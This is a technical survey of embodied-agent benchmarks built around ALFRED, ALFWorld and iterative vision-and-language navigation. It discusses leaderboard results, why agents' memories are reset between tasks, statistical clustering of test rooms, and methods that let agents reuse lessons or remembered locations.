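| HLSM (goal sentence only) | 2022 | Yes | 25.1% / 16.3% |
| FILM | 2022 | Yes | 27.7% / 26.5% |
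| CAPEAM | 2023 | Yes | 51.8% / 46.1% |
| ThinkBot | 2025 | Yes | 62.7% / 57.8% |
| ESCAPE | 2026 | Yes | 65.1% / 60.8% |
| RePlan-Bot | 2026 | Yes | 52.1% / 47.6% |
| AtomTree (goal sentence only) | 2026 | Yes | 39.9% / 41.2% |

Differences of a few points between agents may not mean much. When Gong and colleagues ran CAPEAM themselves, it scored 47.6% in seen rooms and 43.2% in unseen ones, about 3 to 4 points below the published figures. ThinkBot and ESCAPE both scored higher than RePlan-Bot, which Gong and colleagues describe as the state of the art, and higher than 50%, though Zhai and colleagues put the best methods below that.

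Agents also depend less on detailed instructions than they used to. The 2019 baseline completed almost no tasks when given only the goal sentence. ESCAPE completes 56.0% of tasks in unseen rooms without the step-by-step instructions, about 5 percentage points less than with them.

### The current leaderboard

Ai2, the research institute that hosted the original leaderboard, announced that it would archive its leaderboards in mid-May 2025 and accept no new submissions. ALFRED's own website now has a leaderboard page that accepts entries by email, at most one every seven days. ESCAPE has the highest scores in the table above, but the table is not the leaderboard, and other agents may have scored higher.

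Researchers run their agents on the test tasks and submit the sequences of actions to a server, which replays them and computes the scores. During the test, an agent may use only colour images and the language instructions, not the simulator's depth data or object masks. Researchers clear the agent's memory between tasks by convention. The published rules do not tell them to, and a replay of the agent's actions would not directly reveal whether they had.

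ALFRED's 2023 *Generalist Language Grounding Agents Challenge* required entrants to use one agent for both ALFRED and TEACh, a related benchmark in which the agent works from a dialogue about the task.

### How researchers use ALFRED in 2025 and 2026

Some recent agents are still tested on the full benchmark, but many researchers now use only part of ALFRED or change how it works. One of the main adaptations is EB-ALFRED, part of EmbodiedBench, a 2025 collection of tests for vision-language models. According to *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), EB-ALFRED has 300 tasks from ALFRED's seen validation set, divided into six groups of 50. Tasks in one group refer to objects indirectly, for example by describing a fridge as something that keeps food fresh. Another group has long tasks, typically of more than 15 steps.

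EB-ALFRED's steps are larger than ALFRED's. According to *RoboAgent* (2026), the agent can use a "find" action to approach any object. It therefore has little searching to do and would gain little from remembering where objects were. EB-ALFRED mainly tests whether a model can interpret an instruction and choose sensible actions in the right order.

*Vanguard* (2026), which reports some of the newest EB-ALFRED results, tests a method in which a small model proposes each action and a larger one takes over when the proposal looks unreliable. Alone, the larger models from two Qwen families succeeded on 74.2% and 67.9% of 1,849 individual steps. These figures can't be directly converted into success rates on whole tasks, because one wrong step can ruin a task, but an agent can sometimes recover from it.

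Newer whole-task results exist for ALFRED itself, though not for EB-ALFRED. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, gave ten models the same 20 ALFRED tasks. The models controlled the agent by writing code, with at most eight rounds of code and 120 steps in the environment. GPT-6 Astra completed 15 tasks, Gemini 4 Argon completed 14, and Claude Fable 5.1 completed seven. The other seven models completed between zero and three each.

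These scores are imprecise because each model attempted only 20 tasks, once each. A score of 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate from about 53% to 89%, so the test cannot distinguish between the top two models. It also cannot show that GPT-6 Astra is better than ESCAPE, which attempted different tasks and had to control every movement itself.

One of the 20 tasks shows how exact ALFRED's goal conditions are. A DeepSeek model cleaned a bar of soap and put it in the bathtub, but met only one of three conditions, because the simulator treats the bathtub and its basin as separate places. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake, then moved the soap to the basin and met all three.

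ReALFRED keeps ALFRED's interface but moves its kind of task into larger, multi-room homes captured by 3D scanning. Agents designed for ALFRED scored lower there on every measure. A map kept from earlier tasks should be more useful in these homes because there is more to search, but ReALFRED still presents each task separately.

Other researchers have tested particular methods on small selections of tasks. *AgentSpec* (2026) uses seven tasks to compare ways of building an agent around a model. *Action- and Language-Conditioned Video Assessment for Embodied Control* (2026) uses 40 tasks to test ALVA, a method that judges an agent's progress from video. *PokeGym* (2026), which is mainly about video games, uses 174.

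| Version | What it keeps from ALFRED | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | Household instructions, camera images, simulated rooms | 300 tasks in seen rooms, larger actions |
| Huang and colleagues | Instructions, goal conditions | 20 tasks, control through code, tighter limits |
| ReALFRED | Household instructions, separate tasks | Larger scanned homes |
| *AgentSpec* | One task of each type, camera images | Adds a list of visible objects within 1.5 metres, limit of 200 steps |
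| ALVA's selection | The 12 movement and object actions, unseen rooms | Agents can learn by trial and error, objects they hold stay visible |
| *PokeGym* | Goal-condition scores, unseen rooms | Leaves out simple pick-and-place tasks |

The smallest selections are useful for checking that a method works on varied tasks, but not for ranking agents, because with only seven tasks, one extra success raises the score by 14 percentage points.

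None of these changes turns ALFRED into a test of carried memory. Huang and colleagues classify both EmbodiedBench and their own tests as not covering memory across sessions. In their ALFRED tasks, the agent has functions for storing information, but these help it only within the current task. ALVA's selection has ten tasks in each of four rooms, so it could provide material for a test of carried memory. (ALFWorld, a relative of ALFRED with a text mode, has been the more common setting for agents that reuse lessons from earlier attempts.)

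### What the gap between seen and unseen rooms measures

Because ALFRED agents start each task with no memory of earlier ones, any advantage they have in seen rooms comes from their weights. In the sub-goal tests, the baseline with progress monitors scored 51% at going to an object in seen rooms and 22% in unseen ones, but 85% and 89% at heating. Shridhar and colleagues explain that microwaves look much alike in every kitchen, so what the agent learned in training carried over to new ones. Room layouts vary more, and the unseen rooms also contain objects whose shapes and colours the agent has never encountered. The overall gap therefore reflects familiarity with both particular rooms and particular objects.

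Agents that build maps usually have a smaller gap between seen and unseen rooms. E.T. and ABP, which choose actions directly from images and language, scored about 30 points higher in seen rooms, while the difference was about 1 point for FILM and 4 for ESCAPE. These agents differ in many ways, but Qian and colleagues made a closer comparison by testing ESCAPE with and without its map-updating component. Removing the component widened the gap on the validation sets from 1 point to almost 16. Knowledge in the weights may have partly compensated for the missing map in familiar rooms but not in new ones.

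AtomTree's language model was not trained on ALFRED demonstrations, and the agent scored 1.3 points higher in unseen rooms than in seen ones, a difference small enough to be chance. This result is expected if the gap between seen and unseen rooms in other agents comes from training. The labels are also less informative for general models such as GPT-6 Astra, because "seen" refers to ALFRED's training set, not to the data the model's developer used.

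An agent with a large gap might still be able to learn during use. It could do badly on its first task in an unfamiliar kitchen but improve quickly if it kept its memory.

Task order is a better guide to learning during use than the size of the gap. If researchers reset the agent after every task, shuffling the test tasks should not change its average score, because no task affects the next. An agent that learns during use should do better on its tenth task in a kitchen than on its first, after allowing for difficulty. ALFRED's unseen test set has enough tasks to test this, with 1,529 directives in 8 rooms. Researchers would need to group the tasks by room, let the agent keep its memory, and vary the order so that easier tasks did not always come last. Repeating the same sequences with the agent's memory erased after each task would show how much the memory helped.

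## Why the agent is reset after every task

The usual reset between ALFRED tasks restores the room and clears the agent's memory. Letting the agent keep its memory would remove only the second part. Researchers have several reasons for resetting, but some apply only to the room and others only to the memory.

| Reason | Does the world need a reset? | Does the memory need erasing? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agents in new places | No | Yes |
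| Comparing agents | Yes, if agents can change it | No, if all agents get the same earlier tasks |
| Running tasks in parallel | Yes, if agents can change it | Only for tasks in the same building |
| Repeating a test | Yes, if agents can change it | Only at the start of the test |
| Undoing irreversible actions | Yes | No |
| Scoring each task separately | Yes, if agents can change it | Yes |

### How well the reasons hold up

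The best reason for erasing an agent's memory is to measure how it copes with new places. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017) introduced Room-to-Room, or R2R, in which agents follow written route instructions through real buildings they have not seen. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation*, prefer to test R2R agents without prior exploration because this clearly measures how well they generalise. If an ALFRED agent kept its memory throughout the unseen test, only 8 of the 1,529 tasks would start in a room it had never entered. Erasing its memory makes the room new to the agent in every task, even if objects are not put back between tasks.

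Comparing agents requires equal starting conditions. In ALFRED this means resetting the world after each task, because an agent that had sliced an apple would otherwise start the next task in a different world from an agent that hadn't. But the agents' memories don't need to be erased. Researchers could give every agent the same tasks in the same order and count any difference in what the agents remembered as part of the result.

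Fixed conditions make progress easy to see. In the 2020 and 2021 PointNav challenges, agents had to reach given coordinates in a new building without a map. Deitke and colleagues report that the winning SPL (success weighted by path length) rose from 0.21 to 0.74 in a year, and that the organisers then retired the challenge as solved.

Independent tasks are also convenient to run. Savva and colleagues point out that simulations can run far faster than real time and on many machines at once. An agent that keeps its memory has to do the tasks in each building one after another, but researchers can still run different buildings in parallel. ALFRED's unseen test would allow eight simultaneous runs, which is slower than splitting up all 1,529 tasks but still practical. Repeating a test exactly is no harder with memory, as long as the agent starts with the same memory and gets the tasks in the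 same order.

Irreversible actions justify resetting the world, but not the agent's memory. The simulator has to replace a sliced apple before a later task that needs a whole one, but the agent doesn't have to forget where the fridge is. This problem doesn't arise in R2R. Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* that the agent's actions there do not alter the environment.

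Resetting both the world and the agent's memory makes it simple to give credit for success. If the world stays as the agent left it, a mug put in the wrong cupboard can cause failures in two tasks. If the memory stays, an agent can sacrifice its first task to explore the building and do better on the rest. Krantz and colleagues therefore score a whole sequence of instructions together.

### What the 2018 recommendations said

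*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* presents the consensus of a working group that wanted to make navigation results comparable. Its seven recommendations include using the stop command and SPL, and measuring distance along the shortest walkable path so that an agent on the wrong side of a wall does not count as close to its goal. The other four are continuous movement, metric units, software for transferring agents to physical robots, and research into agents' internal representations of their surroundings.

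Anderson and colleagues call measuring and reporting prior exposure their "basic principle", though it is not one of their seven recommendations. Even extensive experience in the test environment "may be justified" if researchers document it. The recommendations never require researchers to erase an agent's memory after every task. Testing without prior exploration is one of three acceptable arrangements, along with recorded tours and exploration within a set budget.

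For the last of these, Anderson and colleagues suggest plotting navigation performance against the exploration budget. The plot would show how much an agent gains from getting to know a building, which a single score cannot. They also propose testing exploration separately, by measuring the share of a building that the agent covers while travelling a fixed distance.

The working group also published standard test scenarios, more than 100 per scene. Each specifies only a starting state and a goal, so researchers could run them with or without letting the agent carry over memory from earlier ones.

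### R2R agents that explored the test houses first

The R2R leaderboard's standard category is the "single run". *Learning to Navigate Unseen Environments* (Tan, Yu and Bansal, 2019) cites its rules, which bar agents from attempting a route more than once and from exploring or mapping the test buildings beforehand. Researchers also submitted agents that had explored first and reported those scores separately as "pre-explore" results.

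Wang and colleagues were the first to do this for R2R, in what they called a "lifelong learning scenario". Their agent received the test instructions without the correct routes or destinations. It tried several routes for each instruction, and a second network picked the one that seemed to match the wording best. The agent then trained itself to imitate the chosen routes. Its success rate rose from 43.1% to 60.5%, but Wang and colleagues warned that the result was not directly comparable with standard ones.

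Tan and colleagues sampled routes through the test buildings, used a network to write an instruction for each route, and trained the agent further on these artificial examples, without using the test instructions. Success rose from 51.5% to 63.9%, and SPL rose from 0.47 to 0.61. *Active Visual Information Gathering for Vision-Language Navigation* (2020) applied the same procedure to a stronger agent.

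| Agent | Experience before the pre-explore test | Success, single run | Success, pre-explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Practice on the test instructions | 43.1% | 60.5% |
| Tan and colleagues | Training on artificial instructions in the test buildings | 51.5% | 63.9% |
| *Active Visual Information Gathering* | Training on artificial instructions in the test buildings | 60% | 70% |

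All three gains are large, but they came from further training of the agents' weights, not from memory carried between tasks. The benefit was also specific to the buildings used for that training. When Tan and colleagues trained their agent further in the unseen validation buildings, its success rate there rose from 52.2% to 64.5%, but its success rate in the original training buildings fell from 62.1% to 54.7%.

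*Counterfactual Vision-and-Language Navigation via Adversarial Path Sampling* (2019) objects that pre-exploration methods either train on the given instructions or assume access to all the test buildings at once. Because a real robot would get to know one building and then work there, the paper adapts its agent to each building separately. The agent in *Why Only Text* (2024) gets even less exposure. It makes one practice run per instruction and collects pictures of landmarks along the way. This raised success in unseen buildings by 2.5 percentage points on RxR, a multilingual successor to R2R, without further training. The term "pre-explore" therefore covers very different amounts and kinds of experience.

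SPL also depends heavily on whether researchers count exploration in the path length. Tan and colleagues left it out, to match earlier work by Wang and colleagues. They also tested their agent with beam search, in which it collects many candidate routes for each instruction and then picks the best. Beam search gave a higher success rate, 68.9%, but SPL was only 0.01 because the path length included exploration, which averaged 687 metres per instruction.

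Neither figure fairly measures how much travel exploration would add for a household robot, which could explore once and use the result many times. R2R's unseen test has 4,173 instructions in 18 buildings, about 232 per building. If exploring a building took 1,000 metres, that would add about 4 metres per instruction. With only 20 instructions per building, it would add 50 metres, several times the length of a typical route. Whether exploring in advance is worthwhile therefore depends on how long the robot stays in the building.

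The RxR leaderboard allows prior exposure but labels it. According to Google's *User FAQ*, each entry has a yes-or-no label for "Trained in Test" and another for "Explored in Test", and an agent that uses beam search counts as having explored. This partly follows the 2018 advice, since readers can see that an agent had prior exposure but not how much.

### Why 1,529 tasks are not 1,529 independent trials

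Erasing an agent's memory stops what happened in one task from affecting the next, but it doesn't make the results statistically independent. An agent that cannot recognise the microwave in one of ALFRED's test kitchens will tend to fail every heating task in that kitchen, even if researchers erase its memory after each one, because the room and the agent's weights stay the same.

Statisticians measure the effect of such clustering with the design effect:

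design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of tasks per room, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same room. When ρ is 0, the result of one task doesn't help predict the others in that room, and when ρ is 1, all the tasks in a room succeed or fail together. Dividing the total number of tasks by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent tasks that would give an equally precise estimate.

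ALFRED's unseen test has 1,529 directives in 8 rooms, or about 191 per room. Assume a small correlation of 0.05:

design effect = 1 + 190 × 0.05 = 10.5

effective sample size = 1,529 / 10.5 ≈ 146

The test is then about as informative as 146 independent tasks. ESCAPE, for example, succeeded on 60.8% of the tasks in the unseen test. The 95% margin of error would be about 2.4 percentage points with 1,529 independent tasks, but it is about 7.9 with 146. ThinkBot scored 57.8%, and the 3-point difference is larger than the first margin but much smaller than the second.

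The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and the effective sample size depends heavily on it. It would be about 527 at a correlation of 0.01 and about 76 at 0.1. The calculation also treats all directives in the same room as equally related, although several may describe the same demonstration in different words. However, the difference between two agents can be more precise than their separate scores suggest, because a difficult room may lower both.

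Adding more tasks in the same rooms would hardly help, because with 8 rooms and a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample can never exceed 8 / 0.05 = 160. Spreading the same 1,529 directives over 16 rooms would raise it to about 267. *ObjectNav Revisited* observes that researchers need a large set of episodes to be confident in an average SPL, but the number of buildings matters too.

Results from only a few rooms can be unreliable. Kim and colleagues' agent beat a rival, ABP, on ALFRED's unseen validation set, with a success rate of 13.8% against 12.55%, but lost to it on the unseen test set, with 8.57% against 15.43%. The validation set has 821 directives but only 4 rooms, so at the same assumed correlation its effective size is about 73, far too small to establish a lead of 1.25 percentage points.

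Clustering is only one possible explanation. Kim and colleagues suspect they chose settings that happened to suit the validation rooms. They also saw success rates vary by about 3% when they retrained the same model with different random seeds, and they suggest ranking methods by the average of several versions of each. That would reduce the effect of lucky training runs but would not make up for having only four rooms.

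### Robots that stay in one home

The main objection to erasing memory is that real robots do not work this way. Krantz and colleagues point out that deployed robots stay in the same environment for long periods, while standard navigation benchmarks start the agent on each instruction with no memory of earlier ones. Tan and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which spends most of its time in a home it already knows. If a household robot does ten tasks a day for a year in one home, only the first of its 3,650 tasks begins with no experience of that home.

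Supporters of single-episode tests can reply that every robot starts out in an unfamiliar home, and may face another if its owner moves. Owners may not keep a robot that needs weeks to become useful, and a test that allowed unlimited preparation could hide that slow start. Krantz and colleagues accept the point, since they want agents to be successful and efficient from the start and then to improve.

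This reply is a good argument for keeping tests in which the agent starts with no memory, but not for using only such tests. Two robots could do equally well on their first task in a home and one could be much better by the hundredth, but erasing their memories after every task would hide that difference.

Pre-explore scores do not fill this gap either. Krantz and colleagues describe full prior exploration as a natural upper bound for agents that learn about a building as they work. That is a reasonable limit on how much information an agent could have, but an agent that uses its information well could still outscore one that explored everything and used it badly. A pre-explore test also does not measure whether an agent can learn about a home while doing what its owner asked, as a working robot must.

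## ALFWorld: agents that retry tasks and reuse lessons

Researchers who build agents that learn from experience often test them on ALFWorld, which turns ALFRED's household tasks into text. In *ALFWorld* (2020), Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues had an agent practise in the text version before it attempted the same kinds of task with a camera. Later researchers have often used only the text version.

### From images to text

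At the start of a text episode, the agent receives a goal, such as heating a mug and putting it in the coffee maker, and a list of the furniture and appliances in the room. The command "go to desk 1" returns a sentence listing the objects on the desk. The agent still has to search, because it can't see what is in a closed drawer until it opens it. Other commands let it pick up, put down, clean, heat and cool objects. *HeMeR* (Chun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also gives its agents a list of the available commands at every step, about 30 on average.

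ALFWorld covers six of ALFRED's seven task types. It leaves out slicing and movable containers, and gives the agent a goal without step-by-step instructions. It has 3,553 training tasks and two evaluation sets, one with 140 tasks in rooms from training with the objects rearranged, and the other with 134 tasks in new rooms.

ALFWorld's text version removes much of what makes ALFRED difficult. A single "heat" command replaces a series of movements, door openings and object masks. Shridhar and colleagues trained an agent in text and then ran it in the visual simulator, with and without help.

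| How the agent perceives and moves | Success, seen / unseen rooms |
|---|---|
| Text descriptions and commands | 40% / 35% |
| Simulator, with perfect object recognition and direct jumps between places | 37% / 26% |
| Simulator, with its own object detector and a route planner | 19% / 10% |

In unseen rooms, the agent scored 9 percentage points lower in the simulator than in the text version. It lost another 16 when it had to recognise objects and travel between them, even with a ready-made map of the furniture. A high score on the text version is therefore evidence that an agent can plan household tasks, but little evidence of how well it would do with a camera.

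ALFWorld's text interface lists the furniture and lets an agent reach any piece with one command, so the agent gains little from remembering a room's layout. The main thing left to remember is which drawer or shelf holds which object.

Rooms recur in ALFWorld. The 134 unseen tasks probably come from four rooms, because ALFRED's unseen validation set has only four. Each room would then appear in about 34 tasks, although researchers usually score the tasks separately.

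### Retries, transferred lessons and remembered places

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition of learning, which says that a program learns from experience if its performance at some class of tasks improves with that experience. The definition doesn't specify how wide the class has to be. For a household agent, it could be one task that the agent repeats, all the tasks in one home, or household tasks in general.

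Suppose an agent has to put a mug on a desk, and the mug is in drawer 5, one of 18 places to look in the room. The agent tries the shelves and the other drawers first, and opens drawer 5 just as it runs out of steps. It keeps two notes: "The mug is in drawer 5" and "If the mug isn't on a surface, open the drawers sooner." How useful they are depends on what the agent does next.

| Protocol | Next task | "The mug is in drawer 5" | "Open the drawers sooner" |
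|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | The same task, with every object back in its starting position | Ends the search | May help |
| Transferred lesson | A different task in another room | Useless or misleading | May help |
| Remembered place | A different task in the same room | Helps if the mug is still there | May help |

In a retry, the simulator puts the mug back in drawer 5. An agent that checked the 18 places in random order would need 9.5 checks on average to find it, but with the note about drawer 5 it needs only one. The agent would then probably succeed without being any better at finding mugs elsewhere, so it may improve on retries only because it remembers the location. Researchers could test this by moving the mug between attempts, which would make the note about drawer 5 useless but not the advice about drawers.

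Retries also raise the chance of success even if the agent learns nothing. An agent with an independent 20% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in 12 attempts 93% of the time. A fair comparison therefore needs a control agent that gets the same number of attempts but has its memory erased between them.

### Reflexion: repeated attempts at the same task

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) made such a comparison on the 134 unseen tasks. The agent used GPT-3 with ReAct, a prompting method in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a short account of what had gone wrong and what to do differently. The researchers then reset the environment and, without changing the model's weights, let the agent try again with its latest three accounts in the prompt.

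ALFWorld reports when a task is complete but not when an attempt has failed. Shinn and colleagues therefore ended an attempt if the agent had taken more than 30 actions, or had repeated an action and received the same response more than three times in a row. They also tried having a language model judge whether the attempt had failed.

With the simple rule, the agent solved 130 of the 134 tasks (97%) over 12 consecutive trials, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. It improved most between the first two trials, then steadily. The ReAct agent without written reflections could also retry tasks, but it stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials and finished about 22 percentage points lower.

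The comparison is good evidence that the reflections helped, but it does not show how much of the help came from general advice and how much from remembered locations. Shinn and colleagues describe both. In some cases the agent identified an early mistake and changed its plan, and in others it used several trials to search a room thoroughly.

In one example, the agent improved on its second attempt mainly because it remembered a location. It had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt, it opened several drawers before finding the mug on desk 1. The lamp was on the same desk, but the agent overlooked it, went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and advised looking for the lamp before the mug. On the second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, picked up the mug and switched on the lamp. Remembering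 the location removed the need to search, while the advice about the order made little difference because both objects were on the same desk.

The paper's claim that reflections help an agent "learn from prior mistakes to perform better on the task" is justified if "the task" means the same episode with the same object positions. The results do not show that the agent would do better on its next task, and the 97% score cannot be compared with scores from a single attempt.

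Chun and colleagues gave an agent its stored reflections in later episodes. It succeeded on 44.3% of their ALFWorld tasks, compared with 47.1% for ReAct without reflections, a difference well within the reported variation. Many reflections may have been useful only in the episode that produced them. But the agent used a small model, with 3 billion parameters, which may simply have written poor reflections.

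### ExpeL: lessons from other tasks

ExpeL separates practice from testing. Zhao and colleagues compare it to a student who works through practice problems several times and then gets one attempt at each exam question. During practice, the agent retries tasks with Reflexion and stores its attempts. GPT-4 then compares failed and successful attempts at the same task, looks for patterns across successes on different tasks, and writes a list of general lessons.

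GPT-4 can add a new lesson, or edit, upvote or downvote an existing one. Each lesson starts with a score of two, gains a point for each edit or upvote, and loses a point for each downvote. The method removes a lesson when its score reaches zero, so it can discard lessons based on attempts that succeeded by luck or by a roundabout route.

In the test, the agent receives all the lessons and the records of its successful attempts at the most similar practice tasks. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to choose the actions. They also let the agents retry failed test tasks, so lessons from other tasks can be compared directly with reflections on the same task.

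| Agent | First attempt | After 1 retry | After 2 retries | After 3 retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, with reflections on retries | 40.3% | 47.8% | 52.2% | 54.4% |
| ExpeL with past successes but no list of lessons | 54.5% | 57.5% | 59.7% | 60.4% |
| Full ExpeL | 59.0% | 60.4% | 63.4% | 64.2% |

With experience from other tasks, the agent did better on its first attempt than the ReAct agent did after three retries. When Zhao and colleagues picked the past successes at random instead of by similarity to the current task, the success rate fell from 59.0% to 42.5%, only slightly above ReAct's 40%.

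Some of the lessons clearly apply beyond one room. One advised the agent to consider an object's "nature and its typical usage" when searching. The agent with this lesson went to the stove burners first when it needed a pan and found it immediately, while the ReAct agent expected it in drawers, on worktops or in cabinets and ran out of time. That is general knowledge about kitchens, which a model could also learn in training.

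The records of past successes are harder to interpret because they include where the agent found things. Zhao and colleagues used four-fold validation, which rotates the tasks between practice and testing. This keeps a test task out of the practice set, but not necessarily its room. If the rooms overlapped, the agent might also have learned something about its current room from the record of a similar task. The size of any such effect is unknown.

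Zhao and colleagues describe ExpeL as an agent that "learns from experience without gradient updates", that is, without changing the model's weights. Their results support this description when practice is followed by a test on similar tasks. The results do not show that the agent keeps learning as it works, because its lessons and records stay fixed during the test. Apart from any retries, it would have no more experience to draw on in its hundredth test task than in its first.

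### EDGE, MemHarness and HeMeR

Several 2026 systems combine written lessons with reinforcement learning. *EDGE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *MemHarness* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) both start from GRPO, a training method in which the agent attempts each task several times and the updates favour attempts that did better than the group average. HeMeR is mainly a method for processing an agent's memories faster.

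| System | What it stores | Do test rooms recur? | Baseline | Success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDGE | Written lessons during training, then changed weights | Results do not separate familiar rooms from new ones | GRPO, 82.1% | 90.4% |
| MemHarness | Short principles, each with the situation it came from, and changed weights | No, in a separate test with new layouts | GRPO, 76.4% | 85.2%, or 85.9% with new layouts |
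| HeMeR | Facts about rooms and objects, trained procedures, and current progress | Possibly, but not in the same combination with a procedure | MemRL, which retrieves past attempts, 52.9% | 71.4% |

These scores can't be used to rank the systems. EDGE and MemHarness use the same 7-billion-parameter model, but their GRPO baselines differ by almost 6 percentage points. MemHarness's figure weights the six task types equally, which explains only part of the difference. HeMeR uses a smaller model and allows 30 steps per episode, compared with 50 for MemHarness.

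EDGE checks whether a lesson helps before training on it. For each training task, the agent makes four attempts with the lesson in its prompt and four without. The estimated gain is

Δ = (success rate with the lesson) − (success rate without it).

If three of four attempts succeed with the lesson and one of four succeeds without it, Δ is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. When Δ is positive, training adjusts the weights so that when the agent doesn't have the lesson, it acts more as it would with it. When Δ is zero or negative, training does not use the attempts made with the lesson.

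Four attempts with a lesson and four without give a noisy estimate of its value. If the agent had a 50% chance of success either way, a useless lesson would still appear to help about 36% of the time. EDGE therefore also keeps a running average of each lesson's gain and deletes lessons whose average falls too low. Without this filter, success fell to 72.3%, well below GRPO alone. Xie and colleagues also found that, with a fixed set of lessons, the average gain turned negative after roughly 100 training steps, because advice that had helped the agent when it was weak hindered it once it had improved.

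EDGE kept 96% of its performance when Xie and colleagues withheld the written lessons at test time, so the lessons had served mostly as training aids. This supports the claim that the agent learned from experience during training, but not that it learns during use.

In MemHarness, the agent keeps its notes from training for the test, but rewrites each one to suit the current situation or rejects it. In one note, the advice for an agent that has opened several cabinets and drawers without finding a mug is to try worktops and the sink. This advice can apply in a new room because it doesn't depend on where a particular mug is. The agent's score held up in rooms with new layouts, which is good evidence of transfer.

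However, the trained agent kept most of its improvement over GRPO when it could not consult its notes. With memory switched off, it scored 83.0%, retaining 6.6 of the 8.8 percentage points. The value of the notes at test time is uncertain, because Wu and colleagues list identical memory-off results for the main test and the test with new layouts, including the scores for each type of task. At least one of the two comparisons between memory on and memory off may therefore use scores from different sets of tasks.

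Wu and colleagues also tested whether the agent noticed when a note no longer applied. They took 1,000 situations where a note applied and had a language model change one fact in each, for example by putting a mug in the drawer the agent had just opened. After the change, the agent rejected 6.4% of the notes, compared with 0.6% before, and adapted 56.3%, but it left the other 37.3% as they were.

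HeMeR comes closest to remembering a place, because its stored facts include the locations of objects. Chun and colleagues call a test episode unseen if no single memory covers its combination of procedure and room. For example, an agent that has heated objects in one kitchen and cleaned objects in another might have to heat something in the second, which requires combining the two memories. But the test does not show how much the agent gains from knowing a particular room, because the agent also uses procedures learned elsewhere.

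The way HeMeR processes its memories also affects its score, so its improvement over MemRL doesn't measure the value of the memories alone. A language model normally has to reprocess its whole memory when part of it changes. HeMeR keeps the intermediate results for the unchanged parts, which reduced the time per decision from 0.90 seconds with MemRL to 0.18. When Chun and colleagues removed the component that updates these results piece by piece, success fell from 71.4% to 59.4%.

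None of these experiments shows that an agent gets to know a home, because none compares how an agent performs on a series of different tasks in one room with and without memory of the earlier tasks.

### Training that continues

Continual training on ALFRED stores new experience in the agent's weights rather than in a list of notes. In *Online Continual Learning for Interactive Instruction Following Agents* (2024), Kim, Seo and Choi train an agent on successive batches of demonstrations instead of all at once. New batches introduce new types of task in their behaviour-incremental setting and new kinds of room in their environment-incremental setting. The agent has to learn from each batch without losing the skills it learned earlier, which further training can damage.

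These settings justify saying that an agent keeps learning as its training data grows, but not that it remembers a particular home.

Training an agent on its own attempts can greatly improve its performance. *Re-ReST* (2024) trained a Llama model on attempts at ALFWorld tasks, using only a signal of whether each attempt had succeeded. Success in the 134 unseen environments rose from 8.9% to 37.3%. Because the environments were new, the improvement must have come from skills that transferred, not from remembered object positions.

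ALFWorld may make such transfer easier than a more varied setting would. In *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that ALFWorld's training samples were much more alike than those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Successive steps differ by only one new observation, and the agent chooses from a small range of actions. Training on one sample therefore also changed what the agent was likely to do in others. This can spread bad habits as well as useful ones. Liu and colleagues found that some repeated, unproductive actions became more consistent as training went on.

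*Exploratory Retrieval-Augmented Planning For Continual Embodied Instruction Following* (2025) uses "continual" to refer not to training but to standing instructions, which an agent has to keep following as conditions change. One example, from a simulator other than ALFRED's, is that the mug should always be on the coffee table. The ALFRED version has 16 such instructions, with a change every four, six or eight time steps. To follow them, an agent needs up-to-date knowledge of the home.

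## Iterative vision-and-language navigation: memory kept between instructions

Iterative vision-and-language navigation (IVLN) tests an agent on a series of route instructions in the same building. Krantz and colleagues created it in 2022 by joining the separate episodes of Room-to-Room (R2R) into long tours. None of the ALFWorld experiments follows an agent through a series of different tasks in one place.

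An R2R instruction might tell the agent to leave the bedroom, go down the hall and stop beside a table. The dataset uses scans of 90 real buildings, mostly homes, and has three instructions for each route. The agent has to stop within the usual 3 metres of the goal. Researchers still use single R2R episodes to test new kinds of memory. *NavTTT* (2026), for example, lets an agent retrieve views that are no longer among its recent images, but the agent keeps those views for only one episode. IVLN tests how an agent can use memories of earlier instructions.

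### How a tour works

Krantz and colleagues used a route-planning algorithm to order the R2R routes in each building, keeping the distance between the end of one route and the start of the next short. They did this for two versions of R2R. In the discrete version, the agent jumps between fixed viewpoints and gets a clear panorama at each. In the continuous version, it moves in small steps through a 3D reconstruction and sees noisier images.

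| Unseen validation set | IR2R (discrete) | IR2R-CE (continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 11 | 11 |
| Tours | 33 | 36 |
| Instructions | 2,349 | 1,824 |
| Instructions per tour | 6–100, average 71 | 3–100, average 51 |

Continuous tours are shorter because closed doors and other obstacles divide some buildings into separate areas.

A tour alternates between two phases. In the agent phase, the agent tries to follow one instruction until it stops or runs out of actions, as in ordinary R2R. In the oracle phase, the benchmark takes control and leads the agent to the goal if it is more than 0.5 metres away, then to the start of the next route. The agent's camera stays on, so it can add these views to its memory. Krantz and colleagues compare this to a person showing a robot where it should have stopped and then leading it to the next job.

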